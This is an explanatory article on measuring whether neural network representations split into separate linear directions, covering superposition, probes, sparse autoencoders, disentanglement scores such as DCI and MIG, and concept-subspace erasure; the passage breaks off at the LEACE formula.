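# Measuring whether a neural representation splits into separate, stable directions

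## What it means for a representation to split into directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, which the next layer uses as its input. The list for one input, or for one token (a word or part of a word) in a language model, is called an *activation*. All possible activations at a layer make up its *representation space*, or latent space. The numbers are unlabeled, and interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, would like to break an activation into pieces with separate meanings.

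Most attempts to split a representation into pieces look for directions. A *direction* is a unit vector in representation space, an arrow of length one. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog", that the network encodes along a direction, if this approach is right. Early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to single words, where the step from "man" to "woman" turned out to be close to the step from "king" to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the general claim as the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

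### The additive model

In its usual form the hypothesis treats an activation as a sum:

**h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ + r**

Here h is the activation, w₁ is the direction of feature 1, f₁ is how strongly feature 1 is present, and r is the remainder. Only the step from strengths to activation is linear. Whether a text is in French may be a complicated function of its words, but the hypothesis is about how the network stores the answer. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to store features this way because layers consist mostly of matrix multiplications. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it up in a single step, while other arrangements would take more layers to decode.

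Any activation can satisfy the equation, because any list of 1,000 numbers is a weighted sum of 1,000 directions, one per coordinate, with no remainder. The claim is informative only if the strengths track real properties of the input and a modest number of them accounts for most of each activation.

To read a feature, one takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The result is the feature's strength plus a contribution from r and, unless all the directions are perpendicular, contributions from the other active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly splits a reading into signal, cross-talk and residual. Cross-talk is one form of *interference*, the general term for the effect that one feature's presence has on reading or using another.

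### Three features in a plane

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions must let their directions overlap, and researchers call this *superposition*. Three features in a plane are enough to show the consequences. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, with no remainder. The activation is then (1, 0). Reading feature 1 correctly gives 1, but reading feature 2 gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although feature 2 is absent. If features 1 and 2 are instead both active at strength 1, the activation is w₁ + w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and reading either one gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it should give 1.

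| Active at strength 1 | Activation | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last column applies a threshold at zero, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many networks have this threshold built in as a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU). When only one feature is active, the threshold removes every false reading and leaves the true one intact. Errors arise only when features are active together, so the error rate depends on how often that happens. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 99% of inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the thresholded readings are exact on those inputs. If each feature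 is active on 30% of inputs, about a third of the inputs with any active feature have two or more, and the readings are wrong on that third.

The dot product halves the readings in the middle row, but the activation still contains the information. As long as at most two features are active at once, each point of the plane corresponds to a single combination of strengths, so a more elaborate decoder could recover both strengths. In the bottom row, three equally active features cancel to zero. An input with none of the features also has an activation of zero, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

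Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one line and switch on independently. A linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout with a threshold explains nearly all of it when the features are rare enough. A feature can therefore be present even if it scores poorly on a linear test.

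Training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about +0.31, so a single active feature produces small positive readings on its two neighbours. A threshold at zero doesn't remove these readings, so *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind. A higher threshold would remove the false readings but also shrink the true ones.

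The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so the same number of features can overlap less in a space with many dimensions than in a plane. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far the toy results carry over to large networks. The size of an overlap only partly determines how much two features interfere, and Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, weight it by how often and how strongly both features are active.

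### Finding directions in a trained network

Researchers can inspect the directions in a toy network, but they have to estimate those in a trained language model, usually with one of two tools. One is a *probe*, a simple, usually linear classifier trained to detect a labelled concept from activations. For example, given sentences labelled French or not French, training finds weights whose dot product with the activation separates the two groups.

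A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training objective penalizes using many directions at once. Each unit of the dictionary, called a *latent*, has an encoder that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the rebuilt activation. Training an SAE therefore fits the additive model, where the latents supply the strengths, the decoder supplies the directions, and r is the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not rebuild.

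A probe's weights and a decoder direction are different objects, even when both concern the same concept. In the earlier plane example, with only features 1 and 2 present, the network adds feature 1 along (1, 0). But the vector that reads feature 1 without cross-talk from feature 2 is (1, 0.58), which points 30 degrees away. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point that vectors that read features and vectors that add them transform differently when the representation's coordinates change. Treating one as the other requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles.

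Angles can also change without changing a network's predictions. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible linear map into two trained image classifiers and undid its effect in the next layer. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations (the cosine of the angle between them) shifted by 0.13 on average in one network and by 0.05 in the other. Such a map can also distort the directions of features.

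### Features that are not lines

The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features that a network uses lie along directions, and a weak version, in which some do. Lee and colleagues consider the weak version very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature offered as a counterexample. The strong version has definite counterexamples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for current language-model architectures, but accepts that directions approximate many features well.

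The milder exceptions to the hypothesis are features that fill a plane instead of a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A feature that fills a plane is not always irreducibly two-dimensional. Latitude and longitude, for example, can be separated into two independent quantities. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Real features meet this definition only to a degree, so the researchers score how close each feature comes to splitting.

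They then tested whether models use the circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle and setting the rest of it to its average value changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with that day's. Each circle still lies in a small linear subspace, so the circles fit the additive model if its terms can have more than one dimension. It is unclear how common such features are, and Engels and colleagues were unsure why their search did not find more.

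Other information is not linear in any sense. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, marked each token's position by the size of its contribution. The result resembles the layers of an onion, and any direction cuts across several layers. Networks with 48 or 64 hidden units learned only this solution. Networks with 128 or more learned linear subspaces for each position, so the result shows that non-linear codes are possible but doesn't suggest that large models rely on them.

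Linearity sometimes appears to fail only because the concept was poorly chosen. The standard example is a language model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguishing black from white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, whereas probes distinguishing "mine" from "yours", relative to the player to move, reached 99% at a middle layer. Lee and colleagues conclude from this that a testable claim must name the model, layer, feature and dataset.

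### Five questions behind the word "disentangled"

The goal of disentangled representations is older than the work on superposition. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors asked for representations that separate the *factors* of variation, the causes that make one data point differ from another, such as shape and colour in generated images. Each part of a disentangled representation responds to only one factor or concept. That description combines several properties, and checking each one requires different things.

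| Question | What the tester needs | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Does each part carry only one concept? | Known factors, or labels for several concepts on the same inputs | How strongly each part depends on each concept |
| Does one part hold all of a concept? | The same labels, and access to every part | How many parts are needed to predict the concept, and what remains readable once one is removed |
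| Does changing one concept leave the others alone? | The ability to edit activations, and a reading of the other concepts or of the model's output | Erasing a direction, or pushing activations along it, and recording side effects |
| Does a direction keep its meaning across inputs? | New contexts that contain the concept, or pairs of inputs that differ in one property | Accuracy and response on inputs that played no role in finding the direction |
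| Does retraining produce the same directions? | At least two training runs from different random starts | Matching the directions of one run to those of another |

A "part" may be a single neuron, a direction, a latent, or a *concept subspace* (the span of several directions for one concept), and the choice can reverse a test's result. Shi and colleagues describe two features on two perpendicular axes, with one neuron for each. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. The representation therefore fails the purity test if the parts are neurons but passes if they are directions.

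A concept can also be spread across several latents even when each one is pure. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the weekday circle is likely to use many latents for it, and each may respond to only one day, so that no single latent represents "day of the week". A narrow latent can also activate in place of a broader one on cases the broader one should cover, which researchers call feature absorption. Conversely, one neuron may hold all the information about colour but also respond to shape.

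How well a concept can be read from a representation is a poor guide to how well it can be changed. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a linear boundary between two classes does not ensure a consistent direction for moving an input from one class to the other. A model also may not use a concept that can be read from it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions. Even a correct direction can have side effects. In the plane with three features, adding one unit of feature 1 leaves the thresholded reading of feature 2 unchanged when feature 2 is absent, but halves it when feature 2 is present at strength 1.

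A direction can work well on the data used to find it and still fail on other inputs. GloVe, an early set of word embeddings, solved 75% of word analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger and more varied one. One cause of such drops is that a direction estimated from limited examples also picks up other features that occur alongside the concept. If every French sentence in the sample is also formal, the "French" direction will be partly a direction for formality. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) links this risk to superposition.

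Stability under retraining needs a separate test, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. A tester can retrain the sparse autoencoder on a fixed network, which checks the method of finding directions. Costa and Tolooshams cite several reports of dictionaries that differ from run to run. A tester can also retrain the network itself to check whether the directions come from the task and the data or are specific to one network.

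## Scoring separation when the underlying factors are known

Separation is easiest to measure on data that a program generated, because the program's settings are the factors. Shapes3D, a standard example, contains images of an object in a room, each determined by six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object type and viewing angle. In 2017 and 2018, researchers who trained networks to recover such factors proposed several scores for how well the networks succeeded. Most of the networks were *variational autoencoders*, which compress each image into a few numbers, often ten, and rebuild the image from them. A penalty during training pushes the numbers to be independent of each other.

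In this literature an activation is a *code*, and each of its coordinates is a *code dimension*. Most of the scores follow one procedure:

1. Sample inputs, typically 10,000, and keep the factor values that produced them.
2. Run the network on each input and record the code.
3. For every pair of a code dimension and a factor, estimate how strongly the two are related. The result is a matrix with one row per code dimension and one column per factor.
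4. Reduce the matrix to a single number, usually by comparing the largest entry in each row or column with the others.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) treats estimating the matrix and reducing it to a score as separate choices. The reduction mostly determines which property the score measures, but the estimation method can also change which network scores highest.

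### DCI

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed in 2018. The tester trains a separate predictor for each factor, using the whole code as input. The predictor is usually a *lasso*, a linear regression with a penalty that drives many weights to zero, or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each trained predictor yields an importance for every code dimension, which in a lasso is the absolute value of that dimension's weight.

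Call the importance of code dimension i for factor j Rᵢⱼ. To compute *disentanglement*, divide each row of the matrix by its sum, which gives proportions pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on across the M factors. The score of the row is one minus its entropy:

**Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ** (logarithm to base M)

A dimension that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a dimension that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score is the average across dimensions, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so a dimension that predicts nothing doesn't affect it.

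Here is the calculation for two code dimensions and two factors:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Entropy (bits) | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code dimension 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Code dimension 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

Both rows sum to 1, so they have equal weight, and the disentanglement score is their mean, 0.325. Even a dimension with 70% of its importance on one factor scores only 0.119.

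*Completeness* applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of code dimensions as the base of the logarithm. The first column, 0.9 and 0.3, normalizes to 0.75 and 0.25 and scores 0.189. The second normalizes to 0.125 and 0.875 and scores 0.456. Their mean is 0.323, which is close to the disentanglement score only by coincidence.

*Informativeness* is the accuracy of the predictors. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) scale the factors to run from 0 to 1 and compute informativeness as 1 − 6 × the mean squared error, so that random guessing, which would produce an error of 1/6, scores 0.

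### MIG, SAP and the modularity score

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) replaces the trained predictors with mutual information, the amount by which knowing a code dimension reduces uncertainty about a factor. Testers usually estimate it by cutting each variable into bins, 20 in Locatello and colleagues' version, and counting how often each pair of bins occurs together. For each factor, MIG takes the two code dimensions with the most information about it:

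**MIG = average over factors of (highest information − second-highest information) / entropy of the factor**

*Separated attribute predictability* (SAP) has the same form. Each entry in its matrix is the accuracy of a simple predictor that recovers one factor from one code dimension. The score is the gap in accuracy between the best and second-best dimensions for each factor, averaged over factors.

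The *modularity score* returns to the rows. If θ is the highest mutual information that a code dimension has with any factor, the dimension scores:

**1 − (sum of its squared information with the other factors) / (θ² × (M − 1))**

The overall score is the plain average over dimensions.

The score depends heavily on the formula. Suppose the four numbers in the table above were mutual informations in bits, and each factor had one bit of entropy. MIG would be 0.6, since the gap is 0.9 − 0.3 for factor 1 and 0.7 − 0.1 for factor 2. The modularity score would be 0.90, because squaring shrinks the smaller entries. The same matrix can therefore score 0.325, 0.6 or 0.90. Values from different scores can't be compared directly, although two scores may still rank a set of networks in the same order.

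### The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores

Two other scores don't use the matrix. Each has the same name as the training method it accompanied, and both require control over the program that generates the data.

For the BetaVAE score, the tester picks a factor at random and generates pairs of inputs that share its value but vary in everything else. A code dimension that encodes the factor should differ little within each pair. The tester averages the absolute difference between the two codes over 64 pairs. The score is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to identify the fixed factor from these averaged differences.

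The FactorVAE score uses batches of 64 inputs that share the same value of the chosen factor. For each batch, the tester divides the variance of each code dimension by that dimension's variance over the whole data set and notes which dimension has the lowest ratio. After many batches, the tester matches each dimension to the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension had the lowest ratio. The score is how accurately these matches predict the fixed factor. With M factors, guessing achieves 1/M on both scores. The later interventional robustness score reverses the test by measuring how far a code dimension moves when the other factors change.

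### What each score rewards

| Property | Score | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|
| One factor per code dimension | DCI disentanglement | Entropy of importances within each row |
| | Modularity score | Squared ratios of mutual information within each row |
| | BetaVAE, FactorVAE | Accuracy at identifying the fixed factor |
| One code dimension per factor | DCI completeness | Entropy of importances within each column |
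| | MIG | Gap between the two highest mutual informations in each column |
| | SAP | Gap between the two best single-dimension predictors |
| Readability | DCI informativeness | Error of predictors that use the whole code |

A code can get the maximum score on one of these measures and the minimum on another. In one two-dimensional code, the first dimension stores two yes/no factors as a number from 0 to 3, and the second is constant. MIG and completeness are both 1 because each factor is stored in a single dimension, but disentanglement is 0 because the only useful dimension encodes both factors equally. In another code, each factor is stored in two identical dimensions. Disentanglement is 1 because no dimension mixes factors, but MIG is 0 because the two most informative dimensions for each factor tie.

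Carbonneau and colleagues consider it more important in practice for each dimension to encode only one factor than for each factor to occupy only one dimension, because some factors need several. An angle stored as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, whereas its cosine and sine change smoothly. A speaker's voice has many components, and even speech experts have no complete list of them.

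### Testing the scores on artificial codes

A trained network is a poor test of a score because nobody knows what the correct value should be. Carbonneau and colleagues instead constructed codes with known properties, without training a network. In one experiment, they stored each factor, an angle θ, in several code dimensions, with no dimension encoding more than one factor. Every code had eight dimensions.

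| Each angle stored as | FactorVAE | DCI disentanglement (forest) | DCI completeness (forest) | DCI completeness (lasso) | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of θ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four copies of θ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| cos θ and sin θ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Completeness should fall as the number of copies rises. With a random forest, it falls to 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four, close to the 0.67 and 0.33 that the formula gives for two and four equal shares out of eight. With a lasso, it stays at a perfect 1.0 because the penalty on weights leads the regression to keep one copy and discard the rest. MIG is 0 for both two and four copies because it depends only on the top two dimensions.

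SAP gives the cosine and sine a score of 0.6 because it uses linear fits. Over a full turn, a linear fit from sin θ explains about 61% of the variance in θ, and a fit from cos θ explains none. The gap is large even though both dimensions are needed to recover the angle. GPT-2's circle of weekdays has this cosine-and-sine form, so a score based on gaps or linear fits could easily misjudge it.

Other tests exposed different faults:

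- **Mixing.** Carbonneau and colleagues blended each factor into two of eight dimensions, so that every dimension carried two factors. Even at an equal blend the BetaVAE score remained perfect. Each factor still left its own pair of dimensions unusually steady, and the classifier needs nothing more than that to identify it.
- **Noise.** When the code was pure noise, DCI disentanglement and completeness with a lasso still exceeded 0.3. The regression learns a few accidental weights, and a few isolated weights look like clean separation. Informativeness reveals the problem, so it has to accompany the other two.
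- **Curved relations.** A code dimension that rose steadily with its factor, but along a curve, lowered many scores although the separation was perfect. Bins of equal width put most samples into the middle bins, which distorts estimates of mutual information.
- **Missing factors.** With eight factors in the code and only some of them measured, the modularity score fell even though the code had not changed. DCI gives no weight to dimensions that predict none of the measured factors, and it held steady.

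Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, which gives separate results for each property and each factor. But it was by far the slowest method they implemented, and a badly tuned forest underestimates separation.

### Rotating a perfect code

All of these scores treat the code's own axes as the parts to be judged. Take a perfect code for two independent factors with equal spread, in which c₁ = v₁ and c₂ = v₂, and rotate it by 45 degrees:

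c₁ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2, c₂ = (v₂ − v₁)/√2

A linear predictor recovers factor 1 exactly as (c₁ − c₂)/√2 and factor 2 as (c₁ + c₂)/√2, where c₁ and c₂ are the code dimensions. Informativeness is still perfect, but every weight now has an absolute value of 0.71. Each row of the importance matrix therefore splits evenly between the two factors and has an entropy of one bit, so disentanglement falls from 1 to 0. The columns also split evenly, so completeness falls to 0. MIG also falls to 0 if the factors have the same symmetric distribution, because both code dimensions then carry equal information about each factor.

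Much smaller rotations also do damage. With linear weights as importances, disentanglement is 0.39 after a rotation of 10 degrees and 0.16 after 20.

Whether a score of 0 is wrong depends on whether the parts are axes or directions, as with Shi and colleagues' rotated pair of neurons. Carbonneau and colleagues consider sensitivity to rotation a defect of existing metrics.

### Measures that depend less on the axes

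Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, replace the axes with directions estimated from the data. For each factor, they train a sequence of linear projections that removes one dimension of the code at a time. At each stage, a small non-linear network learns to predict the factor from the remaining dimensions. Training pushes each projection to discard the dimension that matters least for predicting the factor. The rise in prediction error at each stage gives the importance α of the discarded direction. Each factor ends up with a set of perpendicular unit vectors b, each with its own α.

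*Importance-weighted orthogonality* (IWO) then compares two factors, j and k:

**IWO = 1 − Σ √(αⱼₗ αₖₘ) (bⱼₗ · bₖₘ)²**

The sum runs over every pair of directions, l from factor j and m from factor k. If each factor occupies one direction, the score is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. The rotated code therefore scores 1, and two directions 60 degrees apart score 0.75.

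Geyer and colleagues tested DCI disentanglement and IWO on synthetic codes with ten dimensions and five factors. Each factor was a non-linear function of two dimensions that no other factor used. A random rotation cut DCI disentanglement from 0.99 to 0.21, while IWO stayed at 0.98. When the factors shared dimensions, IWO dropped to 0.61 with or without a rotation, so it is sensitive to real overlap. It remained accurate in codes of up to 250 dimensions.

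They also trained 2,160 variational autoencoders on six image data sets and correlated each score with how well simple models could predict the factors from the code. For logistic regression, the correlation with IWO ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 across the six data sets, while the correlation with DCI disentanglement ranged from −0.39 to 0.79. For random forests, the pattern was reversed on most data sets, as expected, because they split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit from aligned axes.

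The comparison is somewhat biased towards IWO because IWO partly measures how well the factors can be predicted from the representation, which the prediction tasks also measure. When a factor can't be fully predicted, Geyer and colleagues spread the remaining error evenly over all directions, which raises the measured overlap and lowers the score.

Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, do without known factors altogether. Their method requires a *decoder*, the part of a generative model that turns a code into data, and it measures how the output moves when one code dimension changes slightly. That movement is a vector, Jᵢ for dimension i. The average logarithm of its length, plus a constant, is the dimension's *manifold entropy*, a measure of its importance. For two dimensions, the *manifold pairwise mutual information* is the average of:

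**log |Jᵢ| + log |Jⱼ| − log (area of the parallelogram that Jᵢ and Jⱼ span)**

The area is the product of the two lengths and the sine of the angle between them, so the expression equals −log(sine of the angle). It is 0 when the two dimensions move the output in perpendicular directions and grows without limit as those directions become parallel.

Rotating the output doesn't change this score, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. But the measure scores individual code dimensions, so rotating the code can change it. If two dimensions move the output equally far in perpendicular directions, rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves their score at 0. If the directions are perpendicular but one dimension moves the output three times as far as the other, the same rotation raises the score from 0 to 0.51.

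Galperin and Köthe tested the metrics on data from a ten-dimensional torus placed in 20 dimensions and then randomly rotated. They trained two identical invertible networks. The one trained only to fit the data spread importance almost evenly over its 20 dimensions. The other, which was also penalized for the total information shared between dimensions, reproduced the true importances. This match is better evidence than the second network's low shared information, because training minimized shared information directly but did not use the true importances. The metrics can still be misleading. In networks trained on handwritten digits, adding a reconstruction objective concentrated importance in the first 10, 20 or 100 dimensions, whichever number the researchers chose.

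### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Rotation also limits what any method can learn without labels. Suppose a program draws two independent factors v₁ and v₂, each from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve), and renders an image from them. A second program draws u₁ and u₂ from the same distribution, rotates the pair by 45 degrees to get v₁ and v₂, and renders the image the same way. The rotation leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so both programs produce the same distribution of images. A code that separates v₁ from v₂ mixes u₁ with u₂, and no method can tell from the images alone, however many there are, which pair the real program used.

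Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve the distribution and make every new factor depend on every old one. The factors need not be normally distributed, because one can reshape each into a normal variable, rotate, and undo the reshaping. Any code an unsupervised method finds is therefore entangled with respect to at least one set of factors that explains the data equally well.

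The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and Locatello and colleagues stress that it doesn't make success impossible in practice. Real data may have structure that singles out one solution if the method assumes that structure. For example, a classical result shows that independent sources can be recovered from linear mixtures if the sources are not normally distributed. Sparse autoencoders depend on a comparable assumption, that few features are active at once.

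### The large comparison

Locatello and colleagues trained over 14,000 variational autoencoders to find out how unsupervised methods perform in practice. They used every combination of six training methods, six strengths of each method's penalty, eight image data sets and 50 random seeds. All the networks had ten code dimensions and the same architecture. They computed all the scores for each network.

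On average, the training method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Identifying the good runs required labels, because quantities available without them, such as reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the scores. Locatello and colleagues also chose the best setting on one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen setting on another. The chosen setting did at least as well in 81.9% of trials when the score and data set stayed the same. This fell to 59.6% on a different data set and to 52.7%, close to chance, when both the data set and the score changed.

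Agreement between the scores depended on the data. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, and two of its variants, most scores ranked the networks similarly, with modularity the main exception. On the other data sets, the scores agreed mildly. BetaVAE agreed well with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement, although the last two are higher for different properties.

Locatello and colleagues explain the puzzle by separating the two steps of each score. When they applied every reduction to the same matrix, MIG agreed more closely with SAP and DCI completeness than with DCI disentanglement, as the definitions predict. The difference was also harder to see in the networks they tested, which tended to store factors either one to one or thoroughly mixed. In both cases completeness and disentanglement rise and fall together, so agreement on such networks is weak evidence that the scores measure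 the same thing. In one pair of networks that looked about equally well separated, the first had the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33) and the second had the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77).

The choice of score can decide which network a researcher keeps. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of one method on each of two data sets and ranked them by every score. For many pairs of scores, the rankings agreed only weakly, and for some they were negatively correlated. Even scores designed to measure the same property could lead to different choices of network.

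Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that codes with higher separation scores let a classifier learn from fewer examples. The classifier's task was to predict the factors themselves, and they note that other work found benefits for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

### Current use, and the problem with language models

These networks are small and old by current standards, and the comparison gives little evidence about what a modern model has learned. The scores are still used as definitions and as tools. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents software for inspecting biomedical embeddings that includes DCI, MIG and SAP. The software estimates mutual information from nearest neighbours instead of bins, so there is no bin width to choose. On simulated 64-dimensional data, the scores fell as the researchers spread information about the label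 over more dimensions.

Alafrange and colleagues also applied the scores to embeddings of heart recordings and heart scans from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The signal for the PQ interval, a timing measurement of the heartbeat, was more concentrated in the recording embeddings than in the scan embeddings. An analysis with only one labelled factor can show whether a few dimensions hold the information about that factor, but not whether they also hold other information.

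These scores are much harder to apply to language models, because nobody has a complete list of the factors behind a sentence. Locatello and colleagues point out that all the scores they studied need either many labels or the full program that generated the data, and that the true factors may be hard to identify in data that people can't inspect as easily as images. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are the hardest to transfer to text, because they need texts that share one factor while all the others vary independently.

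Even factors that are easy to label may not be independent. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, whose colour depends on its type. If French and formality are correlated in a sample of texts, a code dimension that encodes only formality will also help to predict French, so it will appear to encode both.

In superposition, a representation has more features than dimensions, so at least one dimension must carry several features. The disentanglement score therefore can't reach 1 if every feature is included. IWO allows features to lie along arbitrary directions, but these can't all be perpendicular, so it can't reach 1 for every pair of features either.

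An incomplete list of factors can cause the opposite error, a score that is too high. In Carbonneau and colleagues' test with missing factors, the unmeasured factors had their own code dimensions, and DCI could safely give those dimensions no weight. In a language model, unlabelled features share dimensions with labelled ones. Suppose only tense and number are labelled, and one dimension responds to tense and to a hundred unlabelled features. Its row in the importance matrix could still be (1, 0), which gives a perfect disentanglement score. The informativeness for tense may drop, because the other features act as noise, but the disentanglement score does not distinguish this dimension from one that carries tense alone.

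## Testing one concept against another with probes and erasure

A tester can label two concepts and compare them without a complete list of factors. For example, the tester can check whether the directions in a language model that encode a person's gender also encode the person's profession, and whether removing those directions makes profession harder to decode.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, answer such questions with three separate sets of data, all labelled for both concepts:

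1. On the first set, estimate a concept subspace. Split every activation into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it.
2. On the second set, train linear probes for both concepts on each part.
3. On the third set, measure how accurate the probes are.

An estimated subspace can fit accidents of its data just as a probe can, so it needs its own set. Call the subspace's own concept A and the other concept B. The probes then give four measures:

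| Measure | Definition | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for A inside the subspace | Accuracy for A on the whole activation | Accuracy of always guessing A's most common class |
| Leakage | Accuracy for A outside the subspace | Accuracy of always guessing A's most common class | Accuracy for A on the whole activation |
| Purity | Error for B inside the subspace | Error of always guessing B's most common class | Error for B on the whole activation |
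| Collateral damage | Error for B outside the subspace | Error for B on the whole activation | Error of always guessing B's most common class |

Naowarat and colleagues call the last measure interference. A subspace contains its concept if retention is high and leakage is low. It is disentangled from the other concept if purity is high and collateral damage is low. The raw percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the best and worst cases. A purity of 50% is perfect if B has two equally common classes but may be poor if it has 28. RAVEL, a benchmark for language models, tests related properties by editing activations and checking the model's answers. The four measures need only probes, so they also work for models that don't generate text.

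### Estimating the subspace

The results depend on how the tester estimates the subspace. For example, suppose a text is either French (z = 1) or not (z = −1), and either formal (f = 1) or not (f = −1), with all four combinations equally common. The network adds z along (1, 0) and f along (1, 1), so the activation is (z + f, f).

*Logistic regression*, the usual linear probe, learns the weights that best separate French from other texts. Here the weights are (1, −1), because (z + f) − f = z, so the estimated subspace is the line through (1, −1). *Linear discriminant analysis* finds directions along which the classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class, and here it gives the same line.

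Another approach finds the subspace from the *class means*. French texts have an average activation of (1, 0) and other texts average (−1, 0), so the subspace is the horizontal line. Computing the covariance between activations and labels gives the same line.

The table shows the scores for each method when a probe is the best possible single threshold:

| Method | Inside the subspace | Outside | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Collateral damage |
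|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | z | z + 2f | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Class means | z + f | f | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| LEACE | z | f | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Best case | | | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Position along the logistic regression line predicts French perfectly, but removing that line leaves z + 2f, and a threshold on this value still predicts French correctly 75% of the time. Removing the horizontal line erases French completely, but position along that line depends on both French and formality. As in the earlier plane example, reading a feature and adding it require different vectors, so neither line is best on all four measures.

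LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses both. It reads French with the weights (1, −1) and subtracts the result along (1, 0), which leaves (f, f). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give the general formula:

**r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)**

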